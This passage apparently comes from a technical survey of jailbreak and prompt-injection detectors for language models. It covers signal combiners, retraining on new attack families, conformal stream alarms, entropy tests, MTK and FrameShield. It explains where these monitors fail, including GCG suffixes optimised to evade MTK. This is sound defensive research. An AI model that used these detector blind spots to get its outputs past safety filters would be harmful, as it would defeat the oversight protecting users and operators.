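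### Should a combiner of a few signals do better than a probe?

A combiner of five signals should depend less on shortcuts than a probe over 4,096 activations. The probe receives enough information to recognise most of Fomin's datasets, and five signals should carry far less. A developer can check this by training a classifier to predict each prompt's source from the five signals. If the classifier succeeds, the combiner could use the same information as a shortcut.

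Because a person chose each signal for a reason, the developer can also restrict the weights. If every signal is meant to rise on attacks and the developer forbids negative weights, a new attack that raises one signal and leaves the others unchanged can never lower the combined score. This restriction hardly affected accuracy in Ting and Witten's stacking experiments. However, it would be a bad idea for a signal such as perplexity if the combiner needs to discount it in short prompts.

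A combiner with few signals is more likely than a probe with thousands of inputs to have no input that responds to a new attack. The probe's inputs might contain the relevant information, even if the probe has not learned to use it. If one of the combiner's signals comes from a probe or a guard model, the combiner can also inherit that model's shortcuts.

Comparisons of simpler and more complicated detectors on new datasets give mixed results, and none of them involves a combiner of a few signals:

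- In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, the prototype detector was on average 1.59 percentage points more accurate than a trained classifier on the same text embeddings. The average covers 12 tests in which a detector developed on one dataset had to classify another.
- In Fomin's tests on Llama, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.912 on left-out datasets, while a small neural network reached 0.841 and a linear classifier on the 131,072 sparse features reached 0.838. On Gemma, however, the classifier on sparse features was about 8 points more accurate than the probe on raw activations.
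- An even simpler method, which compares a prompt's activations with the average attack and the average benign prompt, was 5.8 points less accurate than the linear probe on Llama. It did worst on prompt injections.

Using fewer fitted weights therefore doesn't reliably improve results on new data, because it may remove a shortcut but can also remove something the detector needed.

There is little direct evidence on how combiners of a few signals handle attack families absent from training. The papers on the combiners described earlier report no test that held out an attack family. The closest evidence is AlignTree's uneven results on PromptInject, which was absent from its training data. The tests described in this section also used attacks that were not tailored to the detector, so they probably overestimate how well it would stop attackers who adapt to it.

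A developer can test how a combiner handles unseen attacks by leaving out each of ten attack families in turn and comparing the results with those of a combiner trained on all ten. Refitting a logistic regression on five signals takes only seconds. Each comparison should use the same test prompts and the same false positive rate, and the results for each signal alone will show whether any of them responded to the left-out family.

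If one of the signals is a trained probe, the developer also has to retrain the probe without the held-out attack family. Otherwise that family has influenced the probe's score, and the combiner will appear to generalise better than it does. A downloaded guard model usually can't be retrained this way, so the test shows only whether the combining rule works on a family it wasn't trained on, not whether the whole detector does.

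## Retraining when new attacks appear

A developer whose combiner misses a new attack family can retrain it on examples of that family. Each update has five steps:

1. Notice that a new attack family is in use.
2. Obtain labelled examples of it.
3. Refit the combiner, and any trained probe or guard model among its signals, on the old and new examples together.
4. Reset the threshold on recent benign traffic.
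5. Check that the new version still catches the older families.

Refitting a combiner of five signals takes seconds, so most of the work is noticing new attacks and labelling them. Nearly all the evidence on such updates comes from text classifiers and guard models, not from combiners of a few signals.

### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

Measuring how well a detector works over time requires dated attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. Nobody knows how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated usage from the votes. They took 76 templates from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half of the draws favoured the templates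 with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

Most of the remaining jailbreaks come from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers relabelled them by hand. The benign prompts come from WildChat. Nearly every jailbreak contains a different harmful request, so a detector can't succeed by memorising requests.

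The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, as a text classifier on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Real traffic might change faster or slower than the simulated traffic. JailbreakChat templates appear about 40 times each on average, so many test prompts repeat a template from an earlier week. All the jailbreaks are single messages that people wrote to work with any harmful request, and the researchers assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

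### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand would cost too much, so the researchers also tried self-labelling. Humans label only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labels the new prompts as attack or benign. The researchers add these prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, and retrain the detector for use the following week.

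| Training | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter false-positive rate, self-labelling cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, as much as human labels did. In the last month of data, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the self-labelling one caught 99.7%, whether it was retrained weekly or monthly.

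The results were much worse when the initial human-labelled data covered one week instead of a month. At an FPR of 1%, the fixed detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. Self-labelling lowered this to 97.5% with weekly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months, while retraining on human labels raised it to at least 99.7%. At an FPR of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.5% to 97.3%, but self-labelling every two months did not improve it. The researchers ran each variant only once, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

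They also tried to save compute by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. With half of the data, the TPR at an FPR of 1% dropped from 99.8% to 97.8%, no better than without retraining. Uncertain prompts are the most informative if a person labels them, but they are also the ones a detector is most likely to label wrongly.

Another variant, closer to an activation probe, trains only a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 96.4% of attacks without retraining. Retraining on human labels raised this to 99.9%, while retraining on the detector's own labels lowered it to 95.6%.

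### Why gradual change is easier to follow

Retraining can help a text classifier keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks because new wording often first appears alongside old wording. Suppose a detector recognises jailbreaks by the phrase "Developer Mode". A new template keeps the phrase but also claims that the conversation is a test. The detector flags prompts that use this template, so they enter the training set as attacks, and the retrained detector gives the claim some weight. If a later template drops the phrase but keeps the claim, the detector may still catch it.

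A sudden new method offers no such overlap. The detector labels the new attacks benign, and retraining on those labels teaches it that they are. In the earlier two-signal example, the combiner has learned from 1,000 suffix attacks and 1,000 benign prompts. With an FPR limit of 5%, it flags the prompts on which signal A, high perplexity, fires. When 1,000 role-play attacks arrive, signal A fires on only 50, so the combiner labels the other 950 benign, including 760 on which signal B, the guard model's flag, fires. The table shows the likelihood ratios before and after retraining on all 3,000 examples.

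| Signals that fire | Before retraining | After, with correct labels | After, with its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 450 | 245 | 910 |
| A only | 9.2 | 4.7 | 17 |
| B only | 2.6 | 21 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Retraining the combiner on its own labels would make a flag from the guard model alone count as evidence that a prompt is harmless. In real traffic, benign prompts would far outnumber the role-play attacks, so the wrong labels would distort the ratios less, but the combiner would still miss the attacks.

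A combiner may gain little from self-labelling even when attacks change gradually. A text classifier can pick up a phrase it previously ignored, but a combiner computes its labels from the same few signals it then learns from. The rule that best predicts those labels is therefore the one it already has. The small classifier on an unchanged language model may have failed for a similar reason, though it had far more inputs. New labels for a combiner should therefore come from people or from a method that uses information the combiner lacks.

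### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

*JailbreaksOverTime* also describes such a method, the active monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt can unlock other harmful answers:

1. Ignore the prompt unless a moderation classifier considers the model's answer harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the reusable jailbreak template from the harmful request. This works for 95% of prompts.
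3. Insert ten other requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small open model.
4. Flag the original prompt if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

The last step counts kinds of harm because some prompts work for only one request. A long story designed to produce violent content may produce it no matter which request the monitor inserts, and all ten answers then count as one kind. With a general-purpose jailbreak, the model answers each new request, so its answers cover many kinds.

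The monitor needs no training, although the researchers used well-known jailbreaks to choose the ten requests. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on two attack programs absent from the dataset. The table gives the share of all prompts detected.

| Attack | Active monitor | Retrained detector |
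|---|---|---|
| GCG | 59% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 40% | 9% |

The monitor caught four to five times as many of these attacks. The researchers attribute its remaining misses to the second step, where the language model has difficulty separating the template from the request when part of the prompt is gibberish.

The monitor needs the model's answer and then up to ten more answers, so it is better suited to alerting people than to blocking prompts. Its alarms also need review before they can serve as labels, because at a false positive rate of 1% most of them would be false if attacks were rare.

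### Noticing a new family in a stream of attacks

Persist-3 is one of the two methods that Qian and colleagues tested for recognising new kinds of attack in a stream. For each known family, it measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the family's centre, allowing for how widely the family is spread. It then converts the distance into a conformal p-value:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration prompts of family }k\text{ at least as far away as }x\}}{n_k+1}$$

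Here $n_k$ is the number of calibration prompts, which in this case are attacks from family *k* and not benign prompts. If 4 of 99 GCG prompts lie at least as far from the GCG centre as the new prompt, its p-value for GCG is 0.05. A low p-value means that the prompt would be unusual for that family. The method then combines these values in three steps:

1. For each known family, take the negative logarithm of the p-value, so that 0.05 becomes 3.0, and average it over the last ten prompts.
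2. Keep the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the family that best explains the ten prompts.
3. Raise an alarm if the lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Keeping the lowest average matters because GCG prompts look unusual when compared with PAIR prompts, even though both families are known. A method that raised an alarm whenever prompts looked unusual for even one known family would do so for almost every stream. In the main test, the threshold was 2.556, while prompts from a known family average about 1 when compared with their own family. The lowest average reaches the threshold only if, for every known family, the p-values have a geometric mean of about 0.08 or less.

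Requiring three threshold crossings in a row removes many chance alarms, so the threshold can be lower. In a test with shorter streams and the same limits on false alarms, this rule detected 47% of new attack families, compared with 21% for a single crossing.

The alternative, SR-DKW, keeps a running total over the whole stream, so weak evidence can add up. In the results given earlier, it detected 64.8% of the new families, against 45.8% for Persist-3. Each stream in that test had 1,000 attack prompts and switched to the left-out family after the first 500. When Qian and colleagues limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its rate dropped to 37.7%, so its advantage comes from its longer memory. With only eleven attack families in the study, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap.

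A longer memory can also cause more false alarms as streams grow. In another test, Qian and colleagues kept each threshold fixed while streams from a single known family grew from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW, but only from 0.05% to 1% for Persist-3. An operator using SR-DKW would have to set the threshold for the stream length they expect.

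Both methods tend to miss new families that are close to a known one. If a new family produces the same p-values as a known one, no method that relies on those p-values can detect the new family.

Qian and colleagues measured the practical benefit by adding each method to two existing detectors and replaying recorded attacks. After an alarm, they sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review and assumed that the review would stop any attack. The table shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that were intercepted.

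| Existing detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

However, an extra alarm cannot lower these figures, and only five to eight of every 100 extra prompts sent for review were attacks that would have succeeded.

Persist-3 assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack, and the tests include no benign traffic. In deployment, another detector would have to pick out the attacks first, and any attacks it missed would never reach Persist-3. If Persist-3 ran on all traffic instead, ordinary questions would probably look unlike every known attack family and cause constant false alarms.

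The stream also has to contain attacks from one family for long enough to fill the ten-prompt window. When known and unknown attacks alternated every three prompts, Persist-3 detected only 8% of the unknown stretches, compared with 45% when they alternated every twelve. A service with many users might therefore need a separate stream for each account. Qian and colleagues did not test what happens after an alarm, when the developer adds the new family to the known ones.

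### Turning a few examples into a training set

After an alarm, the developer may have only a handful of examples of the new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, showed that this can be enough to update a guard model. They used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, requests in cipher and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. For each strategy, a language model read an observed jailbreak, summarised how it worked and wrote about 1,000 variants with other harmful requests. The researchers called this jailbreak proliferation, and then trained several defences on the variants and benign prompts.

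Fine-tuning a guard model worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of modified versions, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, more than 15-fold. These reductions depended on training with variants of the observed examples. Across both kinds of test attack, the success rate was 12% when the training set only repeated the examples and about 1.3% when it included 1,000 variants per strategy.

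A logistic regression on text embeddings, the defence most like a probe, benefited less from variants, which only about halved the attack success rate. It also lost more of its effectiveness on modified attacks than the guard model did.

Some generated variants are no longer attacks. For example, a language model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but wrote one for a household device that would warn a community of an emergency. A detector trained on such a prompt labelled as an attack could learn to flag harmless questions. None of the six strategies was a GCG-style suffix attack. A language model imitating a suffix would probably produce text with the wrong perplexity, so running the attack program again is the better way to get more suffix attacks for a combiner.

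Peng and colleagues point out that responding to attacks after they occur suits misuse in which each failure does little harm. This approach is inadequate if a single answer can cause a disaster, and it requires someone to find new jailbreaks before many attackers use them.

Later systems automate more of the cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has updated a commercial guard model at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. People still confirm each new threat. They collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique from customers, internal testing, papers and security forums, because the company considers automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. For new kinds of harmful content, the system also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ from the training data, and staff decide whether each group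 is a threat.

The system then generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new technique, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, it applies the technique to harmless requests too. Otherwise the guard model could learn to flag everything in classical Chinese. Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. These are the developers' own figures, and some of the threats were new harmful subjects, such as gambling, rather than jailbreak methods.

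Two other systems collect or generate new attack data without waiting for attacks to appear in their own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. It uses popularity as a rough guide to a dataset's quality, so label errors in a popular collection could still get through. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard model continuously on attacks from a generator that keeps changing its strategies. The guard model caught 95.0% of unsafe examples on average over nine benchmarks, but that figure depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. It also does not measure performance on methods the generator never produces.

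### Resetting the threshold and checking older families

The old threshold can't be relied on after retraining, because the scores may have shifted. Suppose a developer doubles the attacks in the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 and keeps the same 10,000 benign prompts. Even if the new attacks have the same signals as the old ones, logistic regression adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every prompt's log odds. A benign prompt that scored 40% now scores 57%, which is above a threshold of 50%.

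Peng and colleagues reset the guard model's threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before. But they set it using training data that included WildChat prompts, and they also measured refusals on WildChat. They acknowledge that this fit to WildChat may partly explain the low refusal rate, so other traffic could produce more false alarms.

Training only on new attacks can make a model worse at detecting old ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* avoids this by retraining on all the earlier data as well. The training set then grows every week, which adds a lot of compute for a language model but very little for a combiner of five signals.

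Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured forgetting in a small text classifier. Their system looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates a small part of the classifier when it finds them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on each new attack. Its median F1 score on the original kind of data varied by only 0.4 percentage points during the updates and was 85% after the last one. Yang and colleagues still used labelled attacks, in the form of a separate set of jailbreaks, to teach the system what unusual prompts look like.

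Adding a new attack family to the training set can lower an older family's scores below the threshold, even when all the old examples are kept, as in the MTK experiments with SAA-like prompts. To check for this, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same test attacks from each family and count the attacks that only one version catches. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Across twelve families, however, at least one such result would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the developer should confirm the drop on fresh attacks before changing the combiner again.

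## Combining signals without labelled attacks

Retraining helps only once somebody has found examples of a new attack family. A detector can instead learn what benign prompts look like and flag prompts that differ from them, whatever the attack method. How much attack data this saves depends on the detector:

- Some methods need no attack data at all, only benign prompts.
- Others also need plain harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench, but no jailbreaks. These requests are easy to collect, and they don't go out of date when attackers invent a new disguise.
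- The rest need labelled jailbreaks at some point, as supervised combiners do.

A detector called "training-free" or an "anomaly detector" can belong to any of these levels, because attack data can be used at several stages of building it. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) fit the final score of their detector, FrameShield, to benign prompts alone, but the features behind that score come from a network trained partly on jailbreaks. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) train nothing, but they use data to determine whether high or low values of their signal are suspicious. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't train their detector either, but they choose its threshold using labelled suffix attacks.

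| Method | Attack data it needs | What the attack data are for |
|---|---|---|
| Merged p-values | None | |
| MTK | Harmful requests | Anchors to compare new prompts with |
| Entropy trend (Nikolenko and colleagues) | Harmful requests | Finding the suspicious direction |
| Sequential entropy test (Alshaalan and Rodrigues) | Labelled jailbreaks | Setting the threshold |
| FrameShield | Labelled jailbreaks | Learning the features |

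### Turning signals into p-values

A perplexity of 900 and a guard-model score of 0.6 are on different scales, so adding them makes no sense. Without labelled attacks, a developer can put them on a common scale by asking how unusual each value is among benign prompts. With *n* benign calibration prompts, the p-value of signal *j* for a prompt *x* is

$$p_j(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{benign prompts whose signal } j \text{ is at least as high as that of } x\}}{n+1}$$

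Persist-3 uses the same formula with known attacks in place of benign prompts. If 39 of 999 benign prompts have a perplexity at least as high as the new prompt's, and 29 have a guard-model score at least as high, the p-values are 0.04 for perplexity and 0.03 for the guard-model score.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smaller p-value by the number of signals, which gives 0.06. An operator with a target FPR of 5% would let the prompt through. But both signals are fairly high, and Bonferroni ignores the second one. A method named after the statistician Ronald Fisher uses all *m* p-values:

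$$X=-2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln p_j$$

If the signals are independent on benign prompts, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. Here *X* is 13.45. For two signals whose p-values have product *q*, the combined p-value is *q*(1 − ln *q*). For *q* = 0.0012 this is about 0.009, which is low enough to flag the prompt even at an FPR of 1%. The combined p-value is larger than 0.0012 because it includes the probability of every pair whose product is 0.0012 or less, such as 0.001 and 0.9.

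Fisher's method does worse when only one signal responds. Suppose a detector has ten signals, and a suffix attack gives perplexity a p-value of 0.001 while the other nine are at 0.5. Fisher's combined p-value is about 0.16, because the nine uninformative signals dilute the evidence from the tenth. Bonferroni gives 0.01. Choosing between the two methods therefore means guessing whether future attacks will raise several signals a little or one signal a lot.

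### Correlated signals

Fisher's method flags too many benign prompts if the signals tend to be high on the same ones. In the extreme case, the second signal is a copy of the first. A benign prompt with a p-value of 0.036 on both then gets a combined p-value of 0.01, so a detector with a nominal FPR of 1% flags 3.6% of benign prompts. At a nominal 5%, it flags 9.3%.

The developer can fix this by setting the threshold from the values of *X* on a fresh set of benign prompts, as for any other score, instead of from the chi-squared distribution. The signals are correlated in those prompts too, so the threshold accounts for the correlation. With two copies of the same signal and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold rises from 13.3 to about 18.4.

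This fixes the FPR but not the ranking, since a duplicated signal still counts twice while a third signal counts once. Without labelled attacks, the developer can only look for signals that correlate strongly on benign prompts and drop or down-weight some of them.

The method also needs enough benign prompts for calibration. With *n* prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so Bonferroni with ten signals and a 1% target can't raise an alarm with fewer than 999.

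### Which direction is suspicious?

A developer still has to choose the signals and decide whether high or low scores on each are suspicious, and both decisions draw on knowledge of attacks. For example, HiddenDetect usually scores SAA prompts on Llama-3 lower than benign ones. If high scores were treated as suspicious, the SAA prompts would get p-values close to 1, which Fisher's method would count as evidence that they are benign. The developer can treat both high and low scores as suspicious by doubling the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. But if attacks are found at only one end, this wastes half of the allowed false alarms on the other.

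The right direction can even differ between models. Nikolenko and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model considers many next tokens about equally likely and zero when it is certain of one:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. They computed this probability from a middle layer by applying the model's output step to that layer's activations, then measured whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. One measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions. For entropies of 3.1, 2.8, 2.9 and 2.0, five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67.

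A falling trend indicated a harmful prompt on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but a rising trend did on Gemma-7B. τ had an average AUROC of 0.798 on Llama and 0.796 on Gemma when the right direction was used for each model. Using Llama's direction on Gemma would give an AUROC of 0.204, far worse than guessing.

These results concern plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and they depend heavily on the choice of benign prompts. Another measure, the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the suspicious direction, had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama. This fell to 0.348 when Nikolenko and colleagues switched to JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are phrased much like harmful requests. The signal apparently responds more to a prompt's phrasing than to what it asks for. They have not yet compared it with prompt length, which might explain part of the separation between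 harmful and benign prompts. They present it as a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and suggest combining it with other signals.

### Watching for a lasting change in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues use entropy differently. A suffix attack starts as an ordinary request and then changes character, so they look for the point where entropy rises and stays high. Their baseline comes from the system prompt. They take the median entropy of its tokens and a measure of spread, and express each user token's entropy as a number of spreads above or below the median, $Z_t$. They then keep a running total:

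$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total *W* reaches a threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set *k*, an allowance for small rises, to zero in their main tests, and use a threshold of 43.9 in one example. A single token four spreads above the baseline adds only 4 to the total, and a few low-entropy tokens cancel it. But 88 tokens that average half a spread above the baseline trigger the alarm. The detector can therefore catch a fluent suffix with no single improbable word, but a long harmless document with slightly raised entropy could also trigger it.

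The test set contained 1,012 suffix attacks from five families and as many benign prompts, chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the detector's F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version of windowed perplexity and 0.67 for flagging every prompt. The published figures imply that the detector caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. That false-positive rate is too high for most services, though the benign prompts were deliberately difficult.

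Most of the gain came from the running total rather than from entropy. F1 rose to 0.87 when the same running total was applied to each token's improbability, the quantity behind perplexity. The method still uses entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

The score learns nothing from attacks, so a held-out-family test affects only the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out each family in turn, chose the threshold with the other four and tested on the one left out. The sequential test's F1 score averaged 0.47 over six models, against 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Much of the drop comes from the test mix, which has only 100 to 312 attacks for the same 1,012 benign prompts. This change in mix would lower the average to about 0.56 even if the TPR and FPR stayed the same. The two detectors' AUROCs stayed comparable, so leaving out a family removed the sequential test's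 advantage at the threshold but did not make it much worse at ranking prompts.

### Isolation Forest and MTK

MTK produces one number for each layer of the protected model, so it has to recognise unusual combinations of about 30 numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Store the activations of 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts, called anchors, at every layer. A quarter of the benign anchors are harmless prompts that sound harmful. None of the harmful anchors are jailbreaks.
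2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 anchors by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Average the ranks of the ten nearest benign anchors. If the ten closest anchors are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful anchors are closer than any benign one, it is at least 45.5.
4. Collect these averages over all layers into a list, called the trajectory.
5. Score how unusual the trajectory is, using an Isolation Forest trained on benign prompts.
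6. Flag the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold set on benign prompts.

The idea is that a benign prompt stays close to benign anchors at every layer, while a jailbreak looks harmful at some layers and harmless at others as its disguise takes effect. Using ranks also removes the scale of the distances, which varies across layers and models.

An Isolation Forest is a set of random decision trees that need no labels. Each split picks one of the measurements at random and cuts it at a random point between its lowest and highest values. An unusual trajectory tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The score is

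$$s(x)=2^{-\bar d(x)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar d(x)$ is the average number of splits before *x* is alone and *c*(*n*) is the average to be expected in a tree built from *n* examples. Zhang and colleagues use 500 trees with up to 512 examples each, for which *c* is about 11.6. A trajectory isolated after four splits on average scores 0.79, and one that takes 11.6 splits scores 0.5. The forest treats unusually low and unusually high values alike, so nobody has to choose a direction. But it also can't tell a suspicious oddity from a harmless one.

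MTK's average AUROC was 0.940 over ten attacks and four models. In a smaller test with three attacks on Llama-2, replacing the Isolation Forest with other anomaly detectors lowered the average from 0.938 to 0.878 with one and 0.814 with another. A developer who uses such a comparison to choose the anomaly detector is using labelled jailbreaks indirectly, even though the detector isn't trained on them.

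The requests behind the test attacks came from AdvBench, as did some of the harmful anchors, which could have made the test too easy. This overlap probably mattered little, because when Zhang and colleagues took all the harmful anchors from a single collection, the average AUROC was 0.885 with AdvBench and 0.884 with PKU-SafeRLHF.

They also attacked MTK with GCG suffixes optimised to keep the activations near benign anchors and away from harmful ones. MTK caught 76% of these on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. HSF, a small classifier trained on the activations of jailbreaks, caught 28% and 0% of the suffixes optimised against it. MTK did better partly because ranks have no gradient, so GCG had to optimise a substitute. Attacks that try random changes, such as SAA, need no gradient and could optimise against MTK's score directly. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK missed most SAA prompts on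 three of the four models, even though the prompts weren't tuned against it.

### FrameShield

FrameShield is meant to detect fluent attacks such as PAIR, which keep a harmful goal but change how the prompt presents it, which Farzam and colleagues call the framing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite PAIR jailbreaks and benign prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other. This gave them 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network on the protected model's activations to produce two sets of features, one that stays similar when only the framing changes and one that stays similar when only the goal changes.

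The anomaly detector uses only the framing features. From about 1,200 benign prompts, it finds the directions that account for 80% of the variation in benign framing. It rescales the features so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction, then measures how far a new prompt is from the benign average in the directions outside that 80%. A large distance means that the prompt's framing varies in ways benign framing rarely does. If the benign features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so setting the threshold at its 95th percentile, as Farzam and colleagues do, should give an FPR of about 5%.

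One version reads the protected model's last layer. The other uses harmful prompts to choose the best layer, and its accuracy on eight models ranged from 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector. On Llama-2, the last-layer version had 58% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.70. If about half of the test prompts were attacks, these figures mean it flagged around four fifths of the benign ones. The bell-curve assumption may have failed there, and a threshold set on fresh benign prompts would have been safer.

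In a second comparison, on the original PAIR jailbreaks, FrameShield reaches 96% accuracy on Llama-3 and the guard model LlamaGuard reaches 60%. The two were probably tested on different mixes of prompts, because LlamaGuard's F1 score is exactly what a test with only attacks would produce, while FrameShield's implies that most of its test prompts were benign. The attacks in both comparisons are PAIR prompts or rewritten versions of them, so the results provide no evidence about attack families unlike those that shaped the features.

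### What labels gain and what they cost

All these results come from single-score detectors or from anomaly detectors over activations, not from merged p-values of a few named signals. But the running two-signal example shows what such a combination misses. Signal A, high perplexity, fires on 5% of benign prompts, and signal B, the guard model's flag, fires on 2%. A method that uses only these rates ranks B as the stronger evidence because it fires less often. With an FPR limit of 5%, the method flags every prompt on which B fires and can't also flag those on which only A fires without exceeding the limit.

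| Combining rule | Suffix attacks caught | Role-play attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from suffix attacks | 90% | 5% |
| Learned from an equal mix | 50% | 80% |
| Merged p-values, no attack data | 50% | 80% |

A p-value gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how common a value is among benign prompts. The numerator, how common the value is among attacks, has to come from attack data. The supervised combiner catches many more attacks at the same false-alarm rate if most of them are suffix attacks, but the label-free rule catches 16 times as many role-play attacks as the supervised combiner. That advantage depends on luck, because if the guard model had raised more false alarms than perplexity, the label-free rule would have relied more on perplexity and missed the role-play attacks too.

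The strongest argument for anomaly detection is that it doesn't have to assume any particular attack family. But harmless inputs can also be unusual, as when a user regularly writes in a language that is rare in the calibration data or pastes in log files. More benign data can help. Zhang and colleagues' 200 harmless anchors that sound harmful probably contributed to a false positive rate of only 2% on other prompts from the same collection. To collect such examples, though, the developer has to anticipate unusual users instead of unusual attacks.

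Attackers also have no reason to make their prompts unusual. The hand-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's combiner missed would not stand out on perplexity and length, however much benign data was available. Given a third signal, a supervised combiner could learn a combination that is typical of attacks even if it is not rare overall.

### Hybrids

A developer can use both approaches together by giving the anomaly score to the supervised combiner as another signal, but the combiner then learns from known attacks how much weight to give the score. If those attacks look ordinary, the weight will be small, and the score will have little effect when a strange new attack arrives.

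A separate anomaly alarm with its own threshold avoids this but uses part of the false-alarm budget. Suppose the budget is 1%, and the developer gives 0.7% to the combiner and 0.3% to the anomaly alarm. In this invented example, the combiner's stricter threshold lowers detection of known families from 80% to 76%, while the anomaly alarm catches 20% of new attacks that the combiner misses. Overall detection improves if more than one attack in six is new.

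Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a different kind of hybrid, in which their entropy test determines which prompts are sent to LLaMA Guard, a guard model from Meta. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the guard model and left the F1 score about the same, at 0.82 instead of 0.81. They picked the gating threshold on that same stream, so savings elsewhere may differ. The system flags a prompt only if both detectors flag it, so it can't catch any of the 15% of attacks that the guard model misses.

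*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) combines a wider mix of signals. It reports an independent researcher's test of his own tool against prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. One detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, was perfect on synthetic data made for it but caught nothing in 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. Combined with a list of known patterns and a method that aligns prompts with known attacks, it caught 22 of the 30, with two false alarms. In another test, Munirathinam wrote 20 injections too short for the style detector to judge. The combination caught 14 of them, and all 20 once it included a fine-tuned text classifier. The samples are tiny, but the detectors do seem to catch attacks that others miss.

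These experiments did not test either hybrid on held-out attack families. Alshaalan and Rodrigues held out families only when they tested the entropy score alone, and Munirathinam's new documents did not necessarily contain new attack methods. Qian and colleagues came closer when they added Persist-3 to existing detectors and held out whole families, but Persist-3 itself learns from labelled attacks. A held-out-family test of a supervised combiner with an anomaly alarm would have to compare the pair with the combiner alone at the same total FPR. Otherwise the anomaly alarm could appear to help simply because it flags more prompts.
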